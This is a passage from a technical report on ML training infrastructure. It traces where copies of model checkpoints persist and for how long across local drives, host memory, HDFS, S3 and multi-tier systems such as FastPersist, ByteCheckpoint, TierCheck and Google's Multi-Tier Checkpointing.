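FastPersist, from Microsoft's DeepSpeed team, uses local drives as the main place for checkpoints. Its designers found that PyTorch's torch.save used only about 3 percent of one machine's disk speed when a single GPU saved a 0.7-billion-parameter model. It used less than 20 percent of the available speed for all five models in the test. FastPersist makes three changes:

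- **Faster writes.** Data passes through a small pinned buffer in host memory. While one half of the buffer goes to the drives, the GPU fills the other half. In tests with 512 MB of data, a 32 MB buffer worked best.
- **Shared work.** The data-parallel replicas divide the checkpoint among themselves by bytes, so that their shares differ by at most one byte. They agree on the division before training starts and do not need to communicate during a save.
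- **Background saving.** As in DataStates-LLM, the job saves during the next forward and backward passes. A separate process does the writing.

In DataStates-LLM, the data only has to reach host memory before the next optimizer step. In FastPersist it has to reach the drives by then, so saving without a pause requires

disk write speed ≥ checkpoint size / time for the forward and backward passes

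FastPersist wrote up to 146 GB per second on eight machines, about three quarters of their drives' combined peak. At that efficiency, the reference job would take 2.4 seconds to save. If the forward and backward passes took longer than that, the job could save at every step without waiting for the disks. Host memory would hold only the buffers, well under 1 GB per machine, instead of a whole shard.

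Wang and colleagues tested FastPersist on 128 V100 GPUs with GPT-3-style models of 0.7 to 13 billion parameters. It created checkpoints 116 times as fast as torch.save for the smallest model and 28 times as fast for the largest. These speedups depend heavily on the baseline, because torch.save wrote the checkpoint from only one replica, while FastPersist could use all 128 replicas of the smallest model. PyTorch's DCP also divides the writing, so the gain over a current job that uses DCP would probably be much smaller.

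With a save at every step, FastPersist slowed training by less than 5 percent for the models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The team projected a slowdown of less than 2 percent on 1,024 to 2,048 GPUs, but did not have enough machines to test this.

FastPersist argues that its design avoids the risk of losing a snapshot in volatile memory. This is true for software crashes and power cuts. But the design keeps each part of a checkpoint on only one machine, so if that machine leaves the job, the newest checkpoint is incomplete.

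FastPersist gives no rule for deleting old checkpoints either. If the reference job saved at every step, it would fill 10 TB of disk on each machine after about 225 steps.

The method is now part of DeepSpeed. PyTorch's *DeepNVMe* describes its use in version 0.17.1 and later, with tests on Azure machines with H200 GPUs and newer-generation NVMe drives. AMD's training software can also use this tier, through a setting listed in *Checkpoint management* for saving to fast local storage on a separate schedule from ordinary checkpoints.

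### After the job ends, crashes or loses a machine

Megatron Bridge classes local checkpoints as "non-persistent". The term describes their purpose better than their lifetime, since the last one can stay on an SSD for months.

| Event | Files on an SSD | Files on a RAM disk | What removes the remaining files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A later save succeeds | Older versions deleted | Older versions deleted | Automatic cleanup |
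| The training program crashes | Stay | Stay | Cleanup after the job restarts and saves again |
| The machine loses power | Stay | Lost | Cleanup, if the machine rejoins with the same process numbers |
| The job ends | Stay | Stay until a reboot | The operator |
| A faulty machine leaves the job | Stay on that machine | Lost when someone switches it off | The operator |

NVIDIA documents the first two cases well. Its software can also restore a checkpoint after a power cut if the files are on SSDs, but its guides do not cover how a power cut affects each kind of disk. For the last two cases, NVIDIA explains how to keep training but not how to remove the files.

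**When the job ends**, the last checkpoint stays on disk because cleanup runs only after a newer save. NVIDIA's example program deletes its checkpoint directory at the end, but only from process 0, which is enough when all the processes run on one machine. If a developer copied the example into the reference job, the files on the other 127 machines would remain. If each file were stored on two machines, those 127 would still hold a complete checkpoint, because the partner of process 0's machine would have copies of the deleted files.

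If a job crashes and restarts on the same machines, it can use the local files and later replace them. If the operators instead give up on the job or move it to another cluster, the files stay on the disks, as they would if the job had ended normally.

NVIDIA's *Resiliency* describes how a job can exclude unhealthy processes and replace them with reserves. A machine removed for repair no longer takes part in cleanup, so its disk keeps the last files it wrote. In the reference job with two copies, that is 88.6 GB of finished files, or a 64th of the training state, and up to twice as much if the machine failed during a save.

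At the two failure rates from the start of this report, the reference job would have between 26 and 164 interruptions in 54 days. If GPU faults caused 58.7 percent of them, as in Meta's run, and each fault led to a machine being replaced, between 15 and 96 machines would leave with checkpoint files on their disks. Some machines would hold the same parts of the training state, and the files would come from different training steps, so nobody could use them to resume training exactly. But they would still contain a substantial part of the model's weights.

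The operator therefore has to decide who erases the drives, and whether they do so before a machine goes to a repair company or another customer. If a machine is too broken to start, someone may have to remove the drives to erase or destroy them.

### Counting rule

For NVIDIA's software, *F* is the replication_factor, or 1 if replication is off. The table applies to jobs that remove duplicate data before saving. NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.tensor_aware_state_dict* includes a step that does this, and the default method in Megatron Bridge appears to use it.

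| Method | Complete sets on disk between saves | Complete sets on disk during a save | Largest share of a set on one machine, reference job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA, groups spread across machines | *F* | up to 2*F* | *F*/128 |
| NVIDIA, groups within one machine | *F* | up to 2*F* | 1/128 |
| FastPersist | 1 more after each save | The same, plus 1 unfinished | 1/128 |

If these sets are on a RAM disk, they count as copies in host memory. Saving in the background with NVIDIA's software also adds a temporary staged copy there.

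The totals can be much higher if a program does not divide the model. In NVIDIA's basic example, every process saves all the weights of a tiny model. Eight processes with a factor of 2 therefore produce 16 complete copies of the weights, all on one machine if the processes share it.

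## How does a checkpoint reach remote storage, and how long does it stay there?

Checkpoints on a training machine's own disks are of little use to a job that runs elsewhere. A team needs a copy in remote storage to test a half-trained model, fine-tune it on another cluster or go back to last month's weights. ByteDance has published several accounts of how it makes and keeps such copies.

ByteDance mostly uses the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), open-source software that spreads files over many storage machines. A server called the NameNode keeps a list of the files and where each piece of them is stored, and the other machines hold the data. ByteDance rewrote the software for speed, and its version stores hundreds of petabytes and can read or write 10 TB per second.

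### MegaScale: the earlier two-stage design

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the system ByteDance used to train models on more than 10,000 GPUs. For each save, the system first copied the training state to pinned host memory, which took several seconds, and then wrote it to HDFS in the background.

The second stage could be slow. In ByteDance's earlier jobs, saving a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 GPUs to HDFS took 200 seconds on average, and the staged copy had to stay in host memory for most of that time.

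To speed up recovery, MegaScale had one process in each group read the shared data from HDFS and send it to the others over the GPU network. One production run needed more than 100 repairs and restarts over several weeks.

### ByteCheckpoint: a save, step by step

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer system from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong. The system builds on PyTorch's DCP code and splits the slow second stage into smaller, overlapping steps.

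Before the first save, the processes plan which of them will write which data, so that they save the shared 16-bit weights only once. According to Wan and colleagues, earlier systems had the first replica write all of these weights. In the reference job, each of that replica's 16 machines would then write 88.6 GB, and each of the other 112 would write 38.0 GB.

ByteCheckpoint instead gives each tensor to the process that has the least to write so far, a rule called Worst-Fit. With two processes and tensors of 6, 5, 4 and 3 GB, one process gets the 6 and 3 GB tensors and the other gets the 5 and 4 GB ones. In the reference job, every machine would write about 44.3 GB, which would halve the load on the busiest machines. Unlike DCP, ByteCheckpoint also plans before staging, so host memory should receive only one complete set.

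ByteCheckpoint stages tensors by alternating between pinned buffers, much as FastPersist does. Several processes then write the staged tensors to files in /dev/shm, a RAM disk on Linux. They put weights, optimizer data (including the 32-bit master weights) and small items in separate files.

ByteCheckpoint's upload threads send each file to HDFS as soon as the file is complete. HDFS allows only one program at a time to write to a file, and only at the end of the file, which normally prevents parallel uploads. ByteCheckpoint therefore splits the file into fixed-size sub-files and uploads them in parallel. The HDFS NameNode then joins them into one file by changing its records, without copying the data.

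A single file can upload at 3 GB per second this way, while an ordinary HDFS client averages less than 100 MB per second. In the reference job, each process's 4.75 GB optimizer file would take at least 48 seconds to upload at the lower speed and 1.6 seconds at the higher one. The joining step caused delays at first because the NameNode handled the requests one at a time. ByteDance made the NameNode handle them in parallel and removed some unnecessary checks, which cut the longest delay per file from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds.

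Finally, the processes confirm that they have uploaded everything. The processes on each machine report to a single process, which reports to another machine, and so on up to a coordinator. The usual way of checking this stopped training for about 20 seconds on around 10,000 GPUs, but ByteCheckpoint runs the check in the background. Once the check succeeds, the checkpoint is committed.

| Step | Copy it creates | When that copy goes away |
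| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | None | |
| Staging | Shards in pinned host memory | When a later save overwrites the buffer |
| Serialization | Files in /dev/shm, also in host memory | When the software deletes them, or at a reboot |
| Upload | Uncommitted sub-files in HDFS | They become part of the final files |
| Joining | None, only a new name for the same data | |
| Integrity check | None, but the set in HDFS becomes committed | When someone deletes it |

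The staged shard and its files could take up 88.6 GB on each machine of the reference job. Wan and colleagues do not give the size of the buffers. If two buffers each held a whole shard, the idle one would contain the previous checkpoint, and the total would be 133 GB. A failed upload could also leave sub-files in HDFS. ByteCheckpoint retries failed uploads, but the paper does not describe how it cleans up after a save that never finishes.

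### Loading a checkpoint into a different layout

A job does not always restart on the same number of GPUs. Operators remove faulty machines, the number of available GPUs changes, and developers try other ways of dividing the model. Resharding divides a saved checkpoint differently to fit the new layout.

ByteDance used to adapt checkpoints to new layouts with scripts. A separate job downloaded the checkpoint, divided it again and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint, while the training or evaluation job waited. Each time a script ran, it left another copy in storage, which other jobs often could not reuse because it fitted only one layout. The scripts were also hard to maintain, and the longest had 3,193 lines.

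ByteCheckpoint reshards while it loads, so a job doesn't have to write a new checkpoint. It finds the pieces it needs using a metadata file like DCP's. Suppose one process saved rows 1 to 4 of a matrix and another saved rows 5 to 8, and the new job divides the matrix among four processes. The third process needs rows 5 and 6, so it reads the first half of the second piece.

ZeRO makes this harder because it can cut a tensor in the middle of a row. If two processes share a matrix of three rows and two columns, each gets three numbers, which do not form a rectangle. When DCP saved models trained with PyTorch's sharding library, it first reassembled such tensors by exchanging data between GPUs. That took 4 to 6 seconds in tests with 13 and 30 billion parameters. ByteCheckpoint instead records each process's three numbers as two smaller rectangles, one full row and half of another. This took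 about 0.2 seconds.

Loading a checkpoint also creates temporary copies. Each replica downloads a share of the files to /dev/shm, copies the tensors to GPU memory and sends them to the other replicas. For a while, the new job's machines hold a set of the checkpoint files in host memory as well as the working weights in GPU memory.

Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's platform needed resharding over six months:

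| Reason for loading the checkpoint | Times in six months | Average time with the old scripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resuming pre-training | 1,870 | 31 minutes |
| Moving to another training stage | 13,080 | 11 minutes |
| Evaluation | 19,844 | 10 minutes |

If each case had needed its own script run, the scripts would have taken about 6,600 hours and stored 34,794 extra checkpoints. Many of these checkpoints would have been small, since the platform also trains image and video models, and jobs in two of its three most common training frameworks averaged 25 and 6 GPUs. But the table leaves out every load that kept the original layout.

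In about 95 percent of the cases, weights were loaded onto machines to evaluate or further train a model, not to resume pre-training. These machines often had fewer GPUs than the original job. Load-time resharding avoids storing a new copy, but the machines still receive the weights.

### How fast ByteCheckpoint is

Wan and colleagues compared ByteCheckpoint with DCP and with the checkpointing library in NVIDIA's Megatron. Neither of the older systems could use HDFS, so the team added support for it. Where a cell in the table has two numbers, the older system's time comes first. The 405-billion-parameter model was trained in a production job, and the team did not run an older system on it for comparison.

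| Model | GPUs | Compared with | Pause per save | Time until the save finished | Loading time, same layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, video | 32 | DCP | 16.3 → 0.5 s | 87 → 27 s | 50 → 12 s |
| 4B, video | 128 | DCP | 61.4 → 0.4 s | 236 → 24 s | 106 → 12 s |
| 70B, text | 2,400 | Megatron | 4.7 → 0.4 s | 29 → 13 s | 70 → 49 s |
| 70B, text | 4,800 | Megatron | 4.7 → 0.4 s | 76 → 9 s | 124 → 64 s |
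| 405B, text | 8,960 | None | 0.6 s | 51 s | 129 s |

The paper's main result is that pauses became 54 times shorter on average. That average depends heavily on the second row, where the factor was 161; the other three comparisons averaged about 18. The share of time spent on useful training rose by a factor of only 1.16 to 1.29, even though the calculation assumes a failure in every 100 training steps. PyTorch has since added stored plans and a separate saving process to DCP, so the improvement over a current DCP job is probably smaller.

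In a separate test with a 13-billion-parameter model, overlapping the steps cut save time from 50 seconds to 35, and dividing the work evenly cut it to 20. Reusing the plan made little difference in that test, but it matters more in large jobs, because planning took 62 seconds for the 405-billion-parameter model.

That model used the same layout as the reference job, but with 70 replicas instead of 8. At 14 bytes per parameter, each machine had about 5 GB to save, and the job wrote an average of 111 GB per second, about 1 percent of what ByteDance's HDFS can handle. Total storage speed therefore probably does not explain why the save took 51 seconds.

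One possible cause is the data loader, which prepares the training data and has its own state. The comparisons with DCP and Megatron leave this state out because neither system could reshard it. Including it raised ByteCheckpoint's saving time for the 70-billion-parameter model to 21–25 seconds. For a 7-billion-parameter vision model, uploading the data loader's small files one after another could take 73 percent of the total saving time before ByteDance started uploading them in parallel.

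### Copies for evaluation and later training

ByteDance continued to store converted checkpoints even with load-time resharding. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests its models during pre-training. The tests run on separate clusters, often in other datacenters, because they can use older GPUs and would disrupt the training job's scheduling if they ran on the same cluster.

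For each test, software on the evaluation cluster fetches the weights, leaves out the optimizer data, and merges the shards into safetensors files, a standard format for running and sharing models. It then writes another copy, divided to suit the evaluation GPUs. These are the amounts for one large multimodal model:

| Stage | Data read | Data written | Time spent reading and writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
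| Merging the shards | 2,631 GB | 1,742 GB | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| Resharding | 872 GB | 1,435 GB | 18 minutes |
| Running the tests | 8,954 GB | 0 | 4 minutes |

The last stage read about six times the resharded model's size in data, though that total includes the test questions. Several servers may therefore have held the weights at once.

Merging was slow because it fetched thousands of small tensors one by one over long-distance links. ByteDance now starts copying the necessary shards to the evaluation cluster's storage as soon as the training job begins saving a checkpoint that is due for testing. This cut the average merging time by 76 percent, but it adds a third stored copy of the weights.

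ByteDance ran 3,589 of these evaluations for 19 pre-training jobs in 30 days, or about six per job per day. They exposed 156 serious declines in model quality, many of which the training error alone might not have revealed, so the company has good reason to keep making the copies. Chen and colleagues do not say when the company deletes them. At the same rate, the reference job would have about 340 evaluations in 54 days. If nobody deleted anything, the evaluation cluster would then hold 1,020 sets of 16-bit weights. The merged sets would be the easiest to use, because ordinary software for running models can open them.

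Later training stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, also load the weights on other machines and then save their own checkpoints. ByteDance's AI research division, ByteDance Seed, open-sourced ByteCheckpoint in April 2025, so other developers can use it too, including its utilities for merging and converting checkpoints.

### From SSDs to hard disks, with no end date

ByteDance first stores new checkpoints on servers with SSDs. Evaluation jobs usually download them soon afterwards, and then demand drops unless something goes wrong in training. Once a file has gone unchanged for a set time, ByteDance moves it to servers with hard disks, which are slower. The file keeps its old path, so users can open it as before.

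Wan and colleagues call this time limit a retention threshold, but it determines only when a file moves. They write that all checkpoint files "must be preserved for traceability", meaning that developers can return to any saved point in a run. They give no date after which ByteDance may delete the files.

Stored data grows quickly under such a rule. The large text model in Chen and colleagues' data saved every 200 steps, or about every 28 minutes. If the reference job saved every half hour for 54 days and kept everything, it would store 2,592 full training states, which contain 5,184 sets of weights and take up 14.7 petabytes before any redundancy.

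Crash recovery needs only the newest checkpoint, and ByteDance no longer wants to depend on HDFS even for that one. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports 1,104 HDFS errors and describes a recovery system that uses host memory, SSDs and peer machines instead. Some jobs still start from HDFS. In one multimodal job in Chen and colleagues' data, the download took 300 of the 751 seconds of start-up.

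Deleting a file may not remove it immediately either. In standard HDFS, according to Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Architecture*, a file deleted from the command line moves to a trash directory if the administrator has enabled trash. The user can restore the file until the trash expires. Even then, the storage machines may free the space only after a noticeable delay.

### How many physical copies one file has

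A checkpoint listed once in a directory can be stored several times on disk. HDFS splits each file into blocks, typically of 128 MB, and by default stores each block on three machines, normally one in one rack and two in another. The writing program sends a block to the first machine, which forwards it to the second while still receiving it, and the second forwards it to the third.

Storing one full state of the reference job therefore takes at least 42,000 blocks, 127,000 block copies and 17 TB of disk space. The blocks are scattered, so each storage machine normally holds little of any one checkpoint. With 1,000 machines, each would hold 0.3 percent of it on average.

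If every checkpoint is kept, one storage machine could reveal far more of the model than its share of a single checkpoint suggests. If HDFS chose the machines at random, a machine with 0.3 percent of each of 2,592 checkpoints would hold at least one version of almost every part of the model, in about 44 TB of data. The parts would come from very different moments in training, so they might not form a working model.

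Some files have many more copies for a short time. When thousands of GPUs start together, they all request the same few files, such as the metadata and the embedding weights, which every replica needs. ByteDance therefore copies these files in advance, and its guidelines suggest 64 copies for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs and 128 for 20,000. In a test on 2,048 GPUs, this cut loading time from 38 seconds to 23. HDFS copies whole files, so any other weights in the same file are copied too. The extra copies expire after start-up.

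Erasure coding, which REFT uses in a simple form, takes up less space than replication. The default coded layout in Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Erasure Coding* adds three parity blocks to every six data blocks and puts the nine on different machines. Any six of them are enough to rebuild the data. One full state of the reference job takes up 8.5 TB this way, instead of 17 TB with ordinary replication. The blocks together yield only one complete copy, whereas replication leaves three. Erasure coding does not conceal the data, because each data block contains unaltered pieces of the file.

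Apache Hadoop recommends this layout for data that users rarely read. It would suit ByteDance's older checkpoints, but Wan and colleagues do not say whether the hard-disk servers use it. New checkpoints probably do not use it, because standard HDFS restricts joining coded files, and Chen and colleagues describe three copies as the normal policy.

Amazon S3 stores each file as an object in a container called a bucket. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3* states that most storage classes spread each object over devices in at least three Availability Zones. A zone is one or more datacenters with their own power and network, and the zones are many kilometers apart. These classes can lose an entire zone without losing data, so the remaining zones must hold enough to rebuild every object. A cheaper class, One Zone-IA, stores each object on several devices in a single zone.

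*Building and operating a pretty big storage system called S3* (Warfield, 2023) explains that Amazon uses both whole copies and erasure coding, and that one object may be spread over tens of drives. Neither source gives the ratio of parity to data, so the number of physical copies is unknown. Customers can also turn on versioning, which keeps old versions of an object after someone overwrites or deletes it. A training job that saves every checkpoint under the same name then still accumulates complete checkpoints.

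### Counting rule

Three quantities determine the count:

- *n* is the number of checkpoints that the operator has kept.
- *R* is the disk space used per byte of data: 3 for ordinary HDFS and 1.5 for its default erasure coding.
- *v* is the number of evaluations whose files nobody has deleted.

| Where | Complete sets | Reference job after 54 days | Retention time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training machines' host memory | Up to 2 from the current save, and possibly 1 older | Up to 3 | Until the software deletes or overwrites them |
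| Remote storage | *n* full states, which take up the space of *R* × *n* | 2,592, in the space of 7,776 | No end date at ByteDance |
| Evaluation cluster's storage | Up to 3*v*, weights only | Up to 1,020 | Until the operator deletes them |
| GPUs used for evaluation or later training | At least 1 set of weights per running model | Depends on the jobs | Usually until the job ends |

The reference job's figures assume a save every half hour, ordinary HDFS replication and ByteDance's average rate of evaluation. During a save, remote storage also holds one uncommitted set. To compare systems, this report counts a checkpoint in remote storage as one complete set, however many disks hold the data, because a user needs only one path and one set of permissions to read it. The report gives *R* beside that count.

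## How do systems that use every tier decide what to delete?

ByteDance can keep every checkpoint because its remote storage holds hundreds of petabytes. Host memory fills up after a few saves, so a system that keeps checkpoints there has to delete old ones while training continues. Timing the deletion is hard because a new checkpoint reaches a machine's own memory within seconds, its peer somewhat later and remote storage later still, and some machines finish before others. If the software deletes the old checkpoint before the new one is complete, a failure in between can make the job lose much more training than usual.

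The research system TierCheck (May 2026) and two commercial services from Google and Amazon all keep copies in host memory, on peer machines and in remote storage. Each has a different rule for deleting old copies.

### TierCheck's two kinds of checkpoint

TierCheck works inside DeepSpeed. By default it saves a full base checkpoint every 50 training steps and a much smaller differential checkpoint at every step.

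A differential checkpoint contains gradients, not weights. To recover, TierCheck loads the latest base checkpoint and repeats the optimizer's updates with the recorded gradients, much as Checkmate's shadow nodes do during training. This skips the forward and backward passes. For a 20-billion-parameter model, repeating 100 updates took 16.6 seconds, while retraining those steps took 239 seconds.

TierCheck compresses the gradients before saving them. For tensors with fewer than 100,000 numbers, it stores each gradient in 8 bits. For larger tensors, it keeps only the 1 percent or so of gradients furthest from zero, and stores a 2-byte value and a 4-byte position for each. Finding exactly the largest 1 percent would be slow, so it estimates a cutoff from a sample. At these settings, the saved gradients for one step of the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 24 GB, or 0.4 percent of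 the full training state.

The software groups the records from five steps into one batch. If the job saves a base at step 100 and fails at step 138, TierCheck loads the base, reapplies the updates for steps 101 to 135, and trains the last three steps again.

The result is close to the lost state but not identical, because of rounding and because TierCheck has thrown away most of the gradients. Han and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and stopping it about every 3,000 steps. The training error stayed close to that of an uninterrupted run and ended slightly lower. They expect larger models to tolerate the compression at least as well, since more of their gradients are near zero, but they did not run this test on one. A developer who needs to resume exactly would have to restart from the base and repeat up to 50 steps of training.

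### How TierCheck moves and commits its copies

Both kinds of checkpoint go to the machine's own memory, to a peer machine and to remote storage. TierCheck picks a peer in the same rack. This keeps the frequent copies off the slower connections between racks, but a rack failure would destroy both copies in memory, and the job would then have to use remote storage. Han and colleagues accept this because rack failures are rare.

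TierCheck sends each differential as soon as it is produced, because differentials are small. Bases are larger, so it divides each one into chunks and spreads them over the steps before the next base. In the reference job, each GPU would have about 5.5 GB to send, or about 110 MB per step over 50 steps. If the transfer is unfinished when the next base is due, training stops until it finishes.

A base in remote storage becomes usable in two phases:

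1. Each process uploads its files and then writes a small marker to show that it has finished.
2. One coordinating process checks that all the markers are there and writes a final marker named _COMMITTED.

During recovery, TierCheck ignores any checkpoint without the final marker. Object stores generally cannot create or rename a whole directory in one operation, so without a marker a half-uploaded checkpoint could look complete.

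### Why deleting by age can lose training

It is unsafe for each machine to delete its old checkpoint as soon as it has a newer one. Han and colleagues explain why with a two-machine example. In the version below, machines A and B hold copies of each other's shards. The job has committed its step-100 base to remote storage and is now saving the base for step 150. Machine A is faster than machine B.

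| Event | If machines delete by age | With TierCheck's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A finishes saving its shard of base 150 in its own memory | A deletes its shard of base 100 and its differentials for steps 101 to 150, including the copies on B | A keeps everything |
| B is still saving, and neither machine has finished uploading base 150 | B still has its own older files | B has its own older files and A's |
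| A fails | A's shard of base 150 is lost, and so are its differentials | A's shard of base 100 and its differentials are still on B |
| The job restarts | From step 100 | From step 150 |

After a failure, each process reports the newest base it can find in any tier, and the job uses the oldest one reported. It then does the same for the differentials. In the first case, A's replacement can find base 100 in remote storage but has no differentials for it. B could rebuild its own shard for step 150, but both shards must come from the same step, so the job loses 50 steps. It would lose fewer if some of A's differentials had reached remote storage before the failure.

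TierCheck prevents this with a watermark, which is the step number of the newest base committed to remote storage. When the coordinator commits a base, it raises the watermark and sends the new value to every process. The machines may delete files from before that base only after this. In the example, the watermark stays at 100 until both machines have uploaded base 150, so A cannot delete its older files before then.

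The machines need extra memory because they have to hold the old base, its differentials and the new base until the upload finishes. Slow remote storage therefore keeps old weights in host memory longer.

### What TierCheck deletes from remote storage

Han and colleagues describe the deletions twice, and the two accounts differ:

| What the watermark has passed | Description of the design | Description of the code |
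| --- | --- | --- |
| Bases in a machine's own memory | Deleted | Deleted |
| Bases in a peer's memory | Deleted | Deleted |
| Differentials in either memory | Deleted | Deleted |
| Differentials in remote storage | Deleted | Kept for one more base interval |
| Bases in remote storage | Not listed | Not listed |

Neither account says that TierCheck deletes old bases from remote storage. If it kept them all, remote storage would grow by a full base every 50 steps. The team's storage test, with a 20-billion-parameter model on four machines, gives a different picture:

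| Moment | Remote storage | Memory of each machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just after a deletion | 228 GiB | 57 GiB |
| Highest level in normal operation | 342 GiB | 171 GiB |
| While old and new bases overlap | 570 GiB | 228 GiB |

A base of this model takes up 228 GiB at 12 bytes per parameter, enough for the 32-bit weights and the two moments. Remote storage therefore drops back to a single base after each deletion, so TierCheck apparently deletes the older remote bases, unless the measurement left out files that TierCheck no longer used. The remaining storage is also too small to include the previous interval's differentials, which take up about 114 GiB, so the test fits the first description better than the second.

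The memory figures suggest that just after a deletion, machines hold no complete copy of their peers' shards. Each machine's shard of a base is 57 GiB, so a machine that held its own shard and its peer's would need 114 GiB for the bases alone, but at that point it holds only 57 GiB. The new base probably reached remote storage before the slow transfer to the peer had finished, and the watermark then allowed the machines to delete the old peer copies. If a machine failed at that moment, the job would have to read the missing shard from remote storage.

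Keeping only one remote base is also a problem for a developer who wants to undo a recent mistake. If the training error starts to rise at step 900 and nobody notices until step 1,000, TierCheck may have no checkpoint from before the rise. The developer would need a separate archive, which would add to the number of checkpoints stored.

The paper does not explain what clears host memory when a job ends. In the tests, TierCheck reloaded its files from memory after the team had killed the training processes, so the files can remain after the program that made them stops. The last base could stay in memory until someone removes it or the machine restarts.

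### TierCheck's results on 16 GPUs

Han and colleagues tested TierCheck on four machines, each with four A800 GPUs and 512 GiB of host memory. A 200 Gbps network connected the machines to each other, and a 400 Gbps network connected them to remote storage. The models had 10 to 40 billion parameters.

Recording differentials at every step lengthened training of the 40-billion-parameter models by 10.7 to 15.1 percent. With the slowdown capped at 3.5 percent, TierCheck could save every 5 steps, Gemini and DataStates-LLM every 11 or 12, and CheckFreq every 21 or 22. These intervals aren't directly comparable, because most of TierCheck's saves were small differentials, while the other systems saved the full state each time.

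TierCheck also worked with five ways of dividing the model, including a mix of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, with an overhead of 11.8 to 15.8 percent. Other systems had trouble with such mixtures, so the result is useful for jobs like the reference job, though the test used only 16 GPUs.

The recovery results need more caution because Gemini's code was not available and Han and colleagues wrote their own version. After a failure, this version wrote its copies from memory to the shared file system and then loaded them from there, whereas the original design reads from memory whenever it can.

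The last column below shows an estimate of how the comparison would change if Gemini had loaded its checkpoints from memory as quickly as TierCheck loaded its bases. The model is a 20-billion-parameter GPT-2.

| Failure | TierCheck | Gemini, as tested | Gemini, loading from memory (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 8.8 s | 33.3 s | 22.4 s |
| One machine | 18.4 s | 33.3 s | 27.5 s |
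| Whole rack | 23.9 s | 33.3 s | Not possible |

TierCheck's advantage would shrink from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.5 after a software failure, and from 1.8 to 1.5 after a machine failure. The rack result is also odd because it uses the same 33.3 seconds for Gemini, even though a power cut would erase Gemini's copies before it could write them anywhere. This probably makes Gemini look better than it is.

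These times include loading the checkpoint and repeating lost work, but not detecting the failure, replacing the machine or warming up the job. Those last three steps took several minutes in Gemini's original tests and would take up most of the interruption with either system.

### Google's Multi-Tier Checkpointing

Google sells a similar system to cloud customers who train models on GPUs or TPUs, Google's own AI processors. *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (Messer and Kakurin, 2025) says the system looks like a single local disk to the training program. The program writes each checkpoint to a RAM disk. A service called the Replicator, which runs on every machine, then copies the checkpoint to one or more peers and, less often, to a bucket in Google's object store.

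After a restart, the Replicator finds the newest complete checkpoint in any tier and makes each machine's shard available on its RAM disk. The training program can load the shard the same way whether it was already there or came from a peer or the bucket.

The Replicator decides where to put copies based partly on how the machines are connected. It can use both a near peer, which is fast to reach but more likely to fail at the same time, and a far peer in another part of the cluster. TierCheck uses only a near peer. When possible, the Replicator also selects peers that already hold the same data. If two data-parallel replicas save identical checkpoints, it pairs their machines and checks that the files match, without copying anything. For very large models, a user can configure the service to assume that the replicas match, so that no machine needs room for another machine's shard.

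#### When Google deletes copies

The Replicator deletes older checkpoints from the cluster once every machine has saved the latest one. If it is still uploading an older checkpoint to the bucket, it keeps that checkpoint until the upload finishes.

In the two-machine example, this rule would also stop machine A from deleting its old files while B was still saving. But unlike TierCheck, Google's service does not wait for the new checkpoint to reach remote storage before deleting the old one. Waiting would hardly be practical, because the service may save to memory every few minutes and to the bucket only every half hour. If a failure destroys every copy of a shard in the cluster, the job has to go back to the last checkpoint uploaded to the bucket.

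Messer and Kakurin do not specify whether "saved everywhere" includes the peer copies. If the phrase covers only each machine's own save, the new checkpoint could briefly have no second copy after the old one is deleted. Jobs with identical replicas would not have this problem, since each replica saves its own copy.

Google Cloud's *Train large-scale machine learning models on GKE with Multi-Tier Checkpointing* recommends backing up to the bucket at intervals of 30 minutes or more. The service stores each distinct piece of data there only once, even if several replicas saved it. It never changes or deletes these backups, and customers are responsible for removing them.

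The guide suggests an open-source tool for this job. Its example command is set to keep 24 hourly, 7 daily and 5 weekly backups, plus one for every month and year indefinitely. But the command only lists the backups it would delete unless the customer adds another option, so someone who copied it unchanged would keep every backup.

Old backups are useful because a customer who distrusts the latest checkpoint can start the job from an older one in the bucket, as MaxText's *Multi-tier checkpointing* explains. It also tells customers to create a type of bucket that can rename a whole folder in one operation, so that each backup finishes cleanly. The rename serves much the same purpose as TierCheck's final marker.

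#### How large the RAM disk has to be

Google Cloud's guide says the RAM disk on each machine should be 2.2 times the size of the local checkpoint for TPUs, and 6.6 times for GPUs with a single peer. It does not explain either number.

MaxText's sizing recommendation probably explains the first. It is twice the size of the local shard plus a margin of 10 to 15 percent, and with a 10 percent margin that comes to 2.2 times the shard size. The doubling presumably leaves room for one finished checkpoint and one in progress. In MaxText's example, a 70-billion-parameter model is spread over 32 machines. Each machine saves 26.25 GB, so it needs 52.5 GB for two versions, or about 60 GB with a 15 percent margin.

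No source gives a similar breakdown for 6.6. It is exactly three times 2.2, so one guess is that a GPU machine needs room for three versions of both its own shard and its peer's: one finished, one in progress and one still uploading. That makes six shards, and 10 percent to spare brings the factor to 6.6. But a TPU machine may also have an upload under way, and by the same reasoning it would need a factor of 3.3, so the guess may be wrong.

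The two rules also start from different amounts of data. MaxText divides the checkpoint among the machines of one slice, a group of TPUs that works much like a data-parallel replica here. Every slice thus keeps a complete set. On GPUs, the replicas can divide one set among themselves before they save. If the reference job ran in both ways, with eight slices of 16 machines in the TPU version, its RAM disks would look like this:

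| | Local checkpoint | RAM disk per machine | Complete sets that would fit in the cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPUs, 12 bytes per parameter | 304 GB | 668 GB | 17 |
| GPUs, 14 bytes per parameter | 44.3 GB | 292 GB | 6 |

These are limits on space, but between saves the disks would normally hold eight complete sets in the TPU version and two in the GPU version.

#### After the job ends

The RAM disks belong to Google's service, not to the training program. According to MaxText, their contents remain after the cluster removes the job's containers. This is useful after a crash, but the last checkpoint can also stay in host memory after a job finishes.

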